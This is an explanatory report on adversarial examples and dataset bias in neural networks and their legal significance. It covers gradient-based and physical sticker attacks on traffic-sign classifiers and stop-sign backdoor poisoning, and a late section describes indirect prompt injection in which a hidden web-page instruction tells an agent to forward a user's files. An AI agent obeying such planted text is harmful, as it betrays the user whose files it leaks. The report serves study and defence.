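# Adversarial vulnerability and dataset bias in deep neural networks: causes, mitigations and legal significance

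## Neural networks and the legal questions their failures raise

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, called weights, which developers set by running an automatic procedure on examples. Companies and public bodies use these networks to read medical scans and to detect pedestrians in front of self-driving cars. The networks have two well-documented weaknesses. Someone can make a network err by slightly altering its input, and a network's outputs can reflect gaps and accidental patterns in the examples used to build it. Either kind of error may injure a person or disadvantage a group, which raises questions about the legal consequences.

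Much of the research on both weaknesses concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. They are also the easiest networks to explain.

### From pixels to scores

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 1.44 million in all. A classifier does arithmetic on these numbers and produces one score for each class. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of slides from a university course, contains a toy version with four pixels, valued 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes. Each class has four weights and a constant. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

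0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum with the weights for "dog" comes to 437.9, and the score for "ship" falls in between, so the classifier's answer is "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and may have many millions of weights. Its output is also a list of scores, and the highest score is its answer.

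A function named softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. In another example from the Stanford slides, a photograph of a cat receives scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". Raising e to these powers gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, so the shares are 0.13 for "cat", 0.87 for "car" and almost 0 for "frog". The largest share, here 0.87, is the network's confidence score.

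Training is the search for weights that give better answers. Developers assemble training data, here pictures with their correct labels, and measure the network's errors with a single number, the loss. A common loss for one picture is the negative natural logarithm of the share the network assigned to the correct class. For the cat photograph, that is −ln 0.13, or 2.04. If the network had assigned 1.00 to "cat", the loss would have been zero. The loss on the whole training set is the average over all its pictures.

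Training software lowers the loss by working out which way to move each weight. *Regularization and Optimization* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a later lecture from the same course, gives the example of a network whose first weight is 0.34 and whose loss is 1.25347. Raising that weight by 0.0001 lowers the loss to 1.25322. The slope, which is the change in the loss divided by the change in the weight, is −2.5, so this weight should go up. The second weight has a slope of 0.6 and should go down. The gradient is the complete list of slopes, one per weight. The software moves every weight a small step against its slope, recalculates the gradient and repeats this many times. In practice it computes the slopes with calculus and estimates them from small batches, commonly of 32, 64 or 128 examples, because using the whole training set at every step would take too long.

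Developers often add a penalty that favours simpler solutions. Neither the loss nor the penalty measures whether the network relies on the parts of a picture that a person would use.

### What test accuracy measures

A network with enough weights can do very well on its training data and badly on anything else, so developers hold back some labelled examples. Johnson and Fouhey (2021), in lecture slides from the University of Michigan, recommend a three-way split: training data for the weights, validation data for choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty, and a test set for the final evaluation. Accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy on new inputs, provided they come from the same source and were selected in the same way.

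That proviso is harder to meet than it looks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in a thousand classes. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best model on the old test set dropped from 83% to 72%. The drop probably didn't happen because researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original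 level, so a small difference in how people had selected the pictures was enough to account for the drop.

Accuracy falls much further when the test images differ more from the training images. *Fast and Useful* (2026) includes results for ResNet-50, a widely used network design, trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The network correctly classified 76.7% of the standard validation images, 65.2% of the images in the replacement set that Recht and colleagues had built, and 24.4% of sketches of the same kinds of object. It correctly classified only 2.5% of ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs, partly because the set's makers picked photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Such selection does not explain the low accuracy on sketches. A figure like 76.7% measures accuracy on images from a particular source and is a poor guide to the same network's accuracy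 in other conditions.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability of being right

The network's 0.87 confidence in the cat example is not necessarily the probability that the picture shows a car. The mistake alone does not show that the figure was wrong, because a sound 87% forecast should still fail 13 times in a hundred. But suppose that the developer doubles every score the network produces. The order of the classes stays the same for every picture, so the network gives the same answers and is right exactly as often. Yet its confidence in "car" for the cat photograph rises from 0.87 to 0.98, and these cannot both be the probability that the same answer is right.

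If a classifier that can answer only "cat", "car" or "frog" is given a photograph of a dog, the probability that its answer is right is zero. Its three softmax scores must still add up to 1, so one of them will be at least a third and may be close to 1. Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google Brain, made this criticism in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, saying that softmax is useful for training but gives a network no way to decline to answer.

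Researchers can check how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a calibrated network as one in which, for example, 80 out of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The 110-layer network in their main illustration had an average confidence substantially higher than its accuracy. They attribute this partly to the loss. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further just by raising the network's confidence.

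Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), however, found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer networks were underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. Multiplying all its scores by one well-chosen number raised its confidence, as the doubling above did, and cut the gap to 1.6 points. Such corrections depend on the data that developers use to choose the number. For another network, EVA, the correction widened the gap when the images were badly corrupted.

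This matters in practice because many systems act on confidence. As Shin and Kim (2026) describe in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, such a system usually accepts confident predictions automatically and abstains from the rest, so a confident error passes unnoticed. This works only if low confidence identifies the likely errors. In the experiments in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), low confidence became a less reliable sign of error as the inputs moved further from the training data.

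### Two kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model err, though a person would still judge it correctly. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels in an image of a yellow school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and a network classified the bus as an ostrich. Visible changes to physical objects can also cause errors. According to Communications of the ACM, a University of Michigan team put brightly coloured stickers on a stop sign in 2017, and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

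Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data used to build a model and the situations or facts the model is meant to represent. It requires no attacker, and often nobody notices it until the system is in use. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that when chest X-ray classifiers trained on images from one scanner were tested on images from another, their performance shifted more than it did when the demographic make-up of the patients changed. Bias in this statistical sense covers the choice of scanner as well as the under-representation of a group of people, and it does not by itself mean that anyone has broken the law.

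### Four legal questions

Suppose a company trains a chest X-ray classifier on images from one scanner and sells it. A hospital uses it on images from a different scanner, and the classifier misses a patient's tumour. This may raise several legal questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

A public authority may ask whether the company or the hospital breached a regulatory duty, such as a rule on testing or on the quality of training data. These duties apply before anything goes wrong, so a company can be in breach even if no patient has been harmed. A patient who has been harmed wants to know who must pay for it. If the classifier misses tumours more often in women than in men, a court may also have to decide whether its use treats women unlawfully. This requires comparing error rates between the two groups, because a single missed tumour does not establish a difference and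 high overall accuracy can hide one. If the hospital later offers the classifier's output in court to show that no tumour was visible on the day of the scan, the judge must decide whether the output can serve as proof and how much weight to give it.

European legislation explicitly allows for this kind of overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans on systems that generate certain sexual images to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the regulation's preamble, the same conduct may also violate criminal law, and the bans do not affect individuals' remedies under national law.

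The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not for payment. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The 2026 amendment left both definitions unchanged. In the example, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, but a hospital that trained a classifier for its own wards and ran it under its own name would be both. The company chose the training images and the hospital chose the scanner, so either may have contributed to the error. According to the amendment's preamble, harmful biases can also result from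 the actions of deployers.

The Act defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market. On that wording alone, a test set split off from the same collection as the training data would seem to qualify, although the experiments by Recht and colleagues show that such a test may reveal little about performance elsewhere. Whether such a test set is good enough for a particular system depends on the Act's substantive duties.

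### Liability and proof

Claims for compensation rest on either fault-based or strict liability. Under fault-based liability, mostly called negligence in common-law countries, the patient must show that the company or the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A company that tested its classifier on several scanners and warned hospitals about the others might escape liability even though the tumour went undetected. Under strict liability, which in this context usually applies to products, the patient does not have to show carelessness but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

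The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The claimant normally bears it, so if nobody can establish why a classifier missed a patient's tumour, the patient gets no compensation. This is a serious obstacle for people harmed by neural networks, because the provider or deployer usually holds the training data, test results and system logs. Legislators and courts sometimes respond by presuming a fact in the claimant's favour or by shifting the burden to the defendant.

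The standard of proof is the degree of certainty the evidence must provide. In civil cases, such as a claim for compensation, English courts apply the balance of probabilities and US courts usually apply the preponderance of the evidence. Both mean that a fact must be more likely than not. Civil courts in much of continental Europe ask whether the judge is convinced, which is in principle a stricter test. A criminal conviction requires much more certainty because the accused may lose their liberty. In England and the United States, the criminal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

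A confidence score of 0.87 does not show that a network's output meets the civil standard of proof in common-law countries, even if a court treats that standard as a 50% threshold. Doubling the raw scores from which the network computes its confidence would have produced 0.98 from the same photograph, with the same wrong answer. A court that wants to know how likely the output is to be right needs the system's error rate on comparable inputs, and must then weigh that rate with the other evidence.

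## What an adversarial example is

The broad definition of an adversarial example, which turns on whether a person would still judge the input correctly, has a narrower mathematical counterpart. Let x be an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, let y be its true label, and let f(x) be the label the model gives it. Another input, x′, is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, and the true label of x′ is still y.

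The difference between x′ and x is the perturbation. The double bars stand for its size, which is at most ε (epsilon). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the most striking case, in which x and x′ look the same to the human eye.

People have to judge whether the last condition holds, because there is no formula for the true label. Researchers usually choose an ε so small that nobody would relabel the image, and then assume that it does.

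### Distance measures and threat models

Attacks on image files typically limit the size of the change to the image, using one of three measures (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Wear and Tear*). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is how many numbers have changed.

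These measures can rank the same changes differently. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million numbers. Raising every number by 2 gives an ℓ∞ size of 2, an ℓ0 size of 1.44 million and an ℓ2 size of 2 × √1,440,000, or 2,400. Changing one number by 200 gives an ℓ∞ size of 200, an ℓ0 size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of 200. The second change is larger by the first measure and far smaller by the other two, though few people would notice either change. None of the three measures closely matches human vision. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but can change most of its numbers.

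A size limit is one part of a threat model, which also covers what the attacker knows, wants and can alter. An attack's success rate means little without these details. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must rely on the model's responses or develop the attack on a substitute model. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. The attacker may be able to edit the image file, or only the physical object in front of the camera.

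### Discovery and the panda image

Two papers from 2013 established the phenomenon. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied software that detects malicious PDF files. The attacker wants the detector to classify a file as harmless even though it still does its damage. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, attacks of this type needed to add fewer than ten keywords to get past a simple linear detector. In a visual example from Biggio and colleagues, which *AdversariaLib* (2016) reproduces, software alters a handwritten 3 step by step until a linear classifier labels it a 7.

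Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks and gave adversarial examples their name. The school bus that a network classified as an ostrich comes from their paper. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 size that would produce a label they chose, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it, and they found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied. In a sample of 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

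That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much quicker technique, the fast gradient sign method. Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, this method leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves every value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

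x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the weights, and ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes, one for each number in the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. In the four-pixel classifier from the Stanford slides, moving each pixel one step in the direction that lowers the cat score reduces that score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8. If the steps were in random directions, their effects on the score would partly cancel out.

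Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet classified correctly. They changed each number in the picture by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon.

The method also worked on whole collections of images. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than they used for the panda. They justified this by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A system that automatically accepts confident answers would have let most of these errors through.

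The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. Iterated attacks work better. They take many smaller steps, recalculating the slopes after each one and keeping the total change within ε. A network that withstands the one-step method may therefore still fail against an iterated attack with the same size limit.

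Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an input made to defeat one model sometimes defeats another. Szegedy and colleagues observed this between networks of different designs and between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, but the rates varied widely. Digits altered to defeat a small network caused errors in 6.6% of cases in a larger one, and the rate in the opposite direction was 20.3%. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network. Digits altered about twice as strongly, to defeat a simple linear classifier, made both networks err nearly half the time. Because of transfer, a black-box attacker can prepare an attack on a model of their own, though it may fail against the target.

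### The road-sign experiments

Everything so far involves data that the attacker can edit directly. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car usually can't edit its image files and has to alter the scene. A colour printer reproduces the alteration with errors, and the camera then records it from changing distances and angles and in changing light. A perturbation as faint as the panda's might not register on the camera's sensor.

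The best-known attempt to overcome this is the stop-sign experiment from the University of Michigan and its partners. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a single pattern that would work across many photographs of a sign, taken under different conditions, and restricted it to the sign's surface. One version was a printed poster the size of the sign. Others were black and white stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art, though Communications of the ACM described the stickers as brightly coloured.

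The team built two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American sign and had a test accuracy of 91%. GTSRB-CNN used a German sign collection, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and had a test accuracy of 95.7%. The attack was white-box. For the stationary tests, the team photographed the signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images classified under the speed-limit label the team chose.

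| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in the baseline tests, so the stickers and posters caused these errors. But the researchers didn't test a car's own recognition system, and they cropped each image around the sign by hand. When they cropped more or less at random, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in about 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, the error rates were 90% and 100%.

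A car also needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. Within months, Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that ordinary detectors still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their method worked against a detector too.

The choice of classifier also mattered. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared the two designs from the original study with several others and found the original ones considerably easier to attack. They also printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. Inconspicuous alterations succeeded against the LISA-CNN design in 100% of cases when it was trained on American signs, but in only 1.7% when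 it was trained on German signs. A third design resisted them completely on both datasets. Later researchers had kept using the two original designs as standard targets, so much of the literature probably overstates how easily such attacks work on other models.

### How often the attacks survive real conditions

The most direct evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, which tested published attacks on four production cars without access to their internal models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack and car function worked (6.7%), compared with a 51.6% success rate in the papers that introduced the attacks. One likely reason is that many production systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. A sticker meant to hide a sign must therefore work almost continuously as the car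 approaches, while a fake sign might need to work only briefly.

Greater distance and steeper angles also weaken an attack. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to three road signs and four everyday objects and took about 300 photographs of each. The patches produced the chosen label in 45% of photographs overall. The rate was 63% from less than a metre away and nearly head-on, close to zero from the same distance at a steep angle, and between 20% and 25% from beyond three metres. A car needs to recognise a sign from much further away than three metres. Yuan and Zhang had also optimised the patches against the same classifier they tested. Pasting a patch into photographs digitally, a common shortcut, would have predicted a 60% success rate for the close, steep views in which the printed patches almost never worked.

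Lighting also affects how well an attack works. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp hid a sign from one detector in 92% of video frames in dim light, but in only 31% in the brightest conditions tested. The researchers drove a Tesla but ran the detector on footage from a separate dashcam, so they did not test Tesla's own system. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that printed patches were less effective at greater distances and in brighter light.

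The car may behave normally even when a network errs, because its other components track objects over time and plan its movements. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection in one component had no effect on the driving system as a whole. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried the patches, and several experiments misled the detector without making the car stop.

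However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success for its patches after printing and in real scenes. In a simulation in *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's vehicle drove ahead of the victim, displaying patterns that it changed during the journey, and diverted the victim to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes. A display that stays in view and adapts avoids some of the problems of a fixed sticker. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) warns that physical studies often present isolated successes, which are hard to generalise from. A fixed sticker is unlikely to defeat a production car chosen at random, but the two successes on production cars show that the risk isn't purely theoretical.

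### Errors that are not adversarial examples

Most errors are ordinary ones that involve no attacker, such as when a network misclassifies a clear, unaltered photograph. The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately collects such photographs. The ImageNet-A dataset, for example, contains pictures that were chosen because a particular network had misclassified them. They fit the broad definition for that reason, but they don't fit the formula because they aren't small alterations of other pictures.

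Random corruption, such as sensor noise or rain on a lens, changes the input without targeting the model's weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of good performance under attack.

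An unfamiliar input differs from anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a dog given to a classifier with no class for dogs. A chest X-ray from a new scanner also differs from the training images across the whole picture, but nobody designed the difference to cause a mistake.

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data so that developers unknowingly build a faulty model. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square, labelled "speed limit", to a collection that developers download. A network trained on that collection could read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with a yellow square. Researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. An ordinary adversarial example exploits a model that the attacker has not changed, so the traces of the attack are in the input. After poisoning, an investigator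 must also examine the training data and the model's weights.

### Worn signs and conspicuous patches

If rust and peeling paint cause a network to misread an old stop sign, the error is an ordinary one, because nobody chose the damage. But Irshad and colleagues showed that an attacker can imitate such damage. They trained an image generator on pictures of clean and damaged traffic signs, then searched its output for realistic damage that made a classifier err. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the 32 participants in a study rated the results almost as natural as real damage.

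Two signs could therefore look equally weathered and cause the same error, even though only one was attacked. The formula doesn't include who made a change or why, and a photograph of the sign may not show this either. Who made the change and why can matter a great deal for who is liable.

An adversarial patch, by contrast, is plainly visible. Its ℓ∞ size may be close to the maximum, because it can turn white pixels black, and the attacker is usually limited by the area the patch covers. The patched image still counts as an adversarial example under the broad definition if people recognise the object behind the patch. For example, a driver who sees a stop sign with odd stickers on it will normally still stop.

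That reasoning fails once the patch covers too much of the sign. *RACF* (2026) reports trials in which a camera controlled a vehicle's brakes. The attack's success depended mainly on how much of the stop sign the patch covered, and the researchers treated 90% to 100% as the effective range. A driver might also miss a sign that was almost completely covered, so covering it that much is closer to removing it than to exploiting a peculiarity of the network.

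### Hidden text and language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that processes and produces text, and an agent is software that lets such a model act, for example by reading email or running code. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and someone has hidden an instruction on that page to forward the user's files. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it, and does not need access to the conversation between user and agent.

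This fits the broad definition of an adversarial example, because someone has altered an input so that the model errs, and a human assistant with the same task would normally see that the sentence didn't come from their employer. Reported success rates vary widely. The survey cites benchmarks with rates above 60%. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. The contest counted an attack only if the agent both carried out a harmful action and met criteria for concealing it, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark rates.

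The formula fits text much less well, because text has no natural equivalent of ε. A pixel can change by one step out of 255 and leave the picture's meaning intact, but two words have no such step between them. The number of words added or replaced is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" into an instruction reverses it, and adding a thousand words of small print may change nothing that matters to the task. The attacker also often has no need to keep the text short. For the security test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan used only places where an outsider could insert text of any length.

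How an agent should respond to a piece of text depends on whether the person who wrote it has the authority to instruct the agent, not on how close an altered page is to the original. The same sentence may be a legitimate order when it appears in the user's message and an attack when it appears on a stranger's web page. A threat model for agents therefore has to specify where the attacker can write, what they can see and which actions count as harm.

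The same difficulty arises on the road when a vehicle uses a model that can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) steered a small robotic vehicle with printed, readable signs, succeeding, at best, in 87% of trials or slightly more. The signs' appearance still mattered. In one driving scene, a sign reading "Proceed" had no effect until the researchers changed its colours. Making such vehicles ignore all text would be dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model given edited street scenes turned right because of an advertisement but drove on when a sign read "Road Closed".

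## Why neural networks have adversarial examples

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reviewed the rival theories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and found no consensus. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field has struggled to explain the weakness fully. The five main explanations concern how networks add up their inputs, how distance works in spaces with many dimensions, how much training data developers have, which patterns the data contains, and how networks store what they learn. Because these explanations imply different remedies, they also bear on whether a developer could have avoided the weakness.

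### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the oldest of the five explanations, local linearity, together with the fast gradient sign method. Its premise is that, near any given image, a network's score behaves much like a weighted sum of the image's pixel values. An image has many pixel values, and an attacker can shift each one in whichever direction helps the attack, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

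For a score that is exactly a weighted sum, the arithmetic is simple. If each input may change by at most ε, the score can move by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and it moves that far when every change has the sign that suits its weight. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.02 and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between two and three steps out of 255. The score can then move by 0.01 × 0.02 × 150,528, or about 30. In the Stanford cat photograph, the scores for "cat" and "car" were only 1.9 apart.

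If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out. With weights of roughly equal size, the typical movement is 0.01 × 0.02 × √150,528, or about 0.08. The aligned change is 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. This is why a network can work on images from a noisy camera and still fail under attack.

Several of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments fit this account. As they increased ε for a handwritten digit, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines. A linear classifier was more vulnerable than a deep network, with an error rate of 99.9% on altered digits, so depth is not the cause. Training a network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, as it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without that training. The account also helps explain transfer, because networks trained for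 the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that networks can also be vulnerable before training. Its theorem concerns networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of a score decides the class. With high probability, the score is no larger than some number a, its slope is at least C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the image. Moving that distance against the slope lowers the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3, or 4a/3, which is enough to turn a positive score negative. Relative to the size of the image, this distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers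 and a smooth non-linear step, which excludes ReLU, a very common choice. An untrained network also doesn't classify images accurately in the first place, so the theorem shows only that common designs are vulnerable when training starts.

Local linearity can't be the whole explanation. If a network were linear around each image, one large step would work as well as many small ones, but as Salvatore and colleagues point out, iterated attacks work better. Having more inputs also doesn't automatically make a classifier more vulnerable. If a developer enlarges every image so that each pixel becomes four identical ones, the classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight, and the largest possible change in its output stays the same. The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but not why training gives so much weight to details that people ignore.

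### Distance in many dimensions

In high dimensions, a classifier can be wrong about a tiny share of all inputs and still have a misclassified input close to almost every input. This is hard to picture because it doesn't happen in two or three dimensions. Real classifiers always make some errors, so according to the geometric explanation, nearly every correctly classified input has a misclassified one nearby.

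Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere each point came from. After 50 million training examples, the network made no errors on 20 million new points. But an attack still found errors by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, which left their true label unchanged. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

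For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to one in 10 million, raises the limit only to about 0.23.

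Photographs do not lie on two spheres, so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images whose numbers can take any value between 0 and 1. They considered a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example lies within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

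1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over all possible images. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97% for any classifier. For comparison, an all-black image and an all-white image, each made of 150,528 numbers, are 388 apart.

But real photographs are far from evenly spread, since almost any image made of random numbers looks like television static. If the photographs in a class used only half the range of each number, U would be at least 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129. That is equivalent to changing every number in the image by a third of its full range, which anyone would notice. The formula is also weak for the ℓ∞ limits that many attacks use. At ε = 0.03 it gives a negative number even when U is 1, although a tighter version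 can do better when there are many classes. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

Other geometric accounts start from the fact that photographs occupy very little of the space of possible images. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that this gives an attacker many directions in which to move away from the data, into regions the training examples don't cover. Salvatore and colleagues measured the effect by adjusting random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the resulting inputs varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 or 20. If the inputs a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the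 whole space, any photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

Across 18 networks, those with smaller class regions tended to have higher robust accuracy. This is only a correlation, and training that makes a network more robust might also shrink its class regions. An attack also does not need unfamiliar directions, since Gilmer and colleagues found their errors on the spheres themselves.

### Too little data

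Two classifiers can agree on nearly every ordinary image but behave very differently under attack. Choosing the robust one requires much more precise information about the classes than achieving high accuracy on ordinary images, so a training set large enough for accuracy may be too small for robustness.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made this argument exact in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their artificial dataset, each class has a centre, and every example is a centre plus large random noise in each of d dimensions. For a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough to build an accurate classifier. That example is a poor guide to any one coordinate of the centre, but its errors cancel out when the classifier adds up all the coordinates of a new input. An attacker can line up the perturbation with those errors so that they no longer cancel.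 To resist an ℓ∞ attack of a given size, any learning method then needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, so four times as many dimensions require about twice as many examples.

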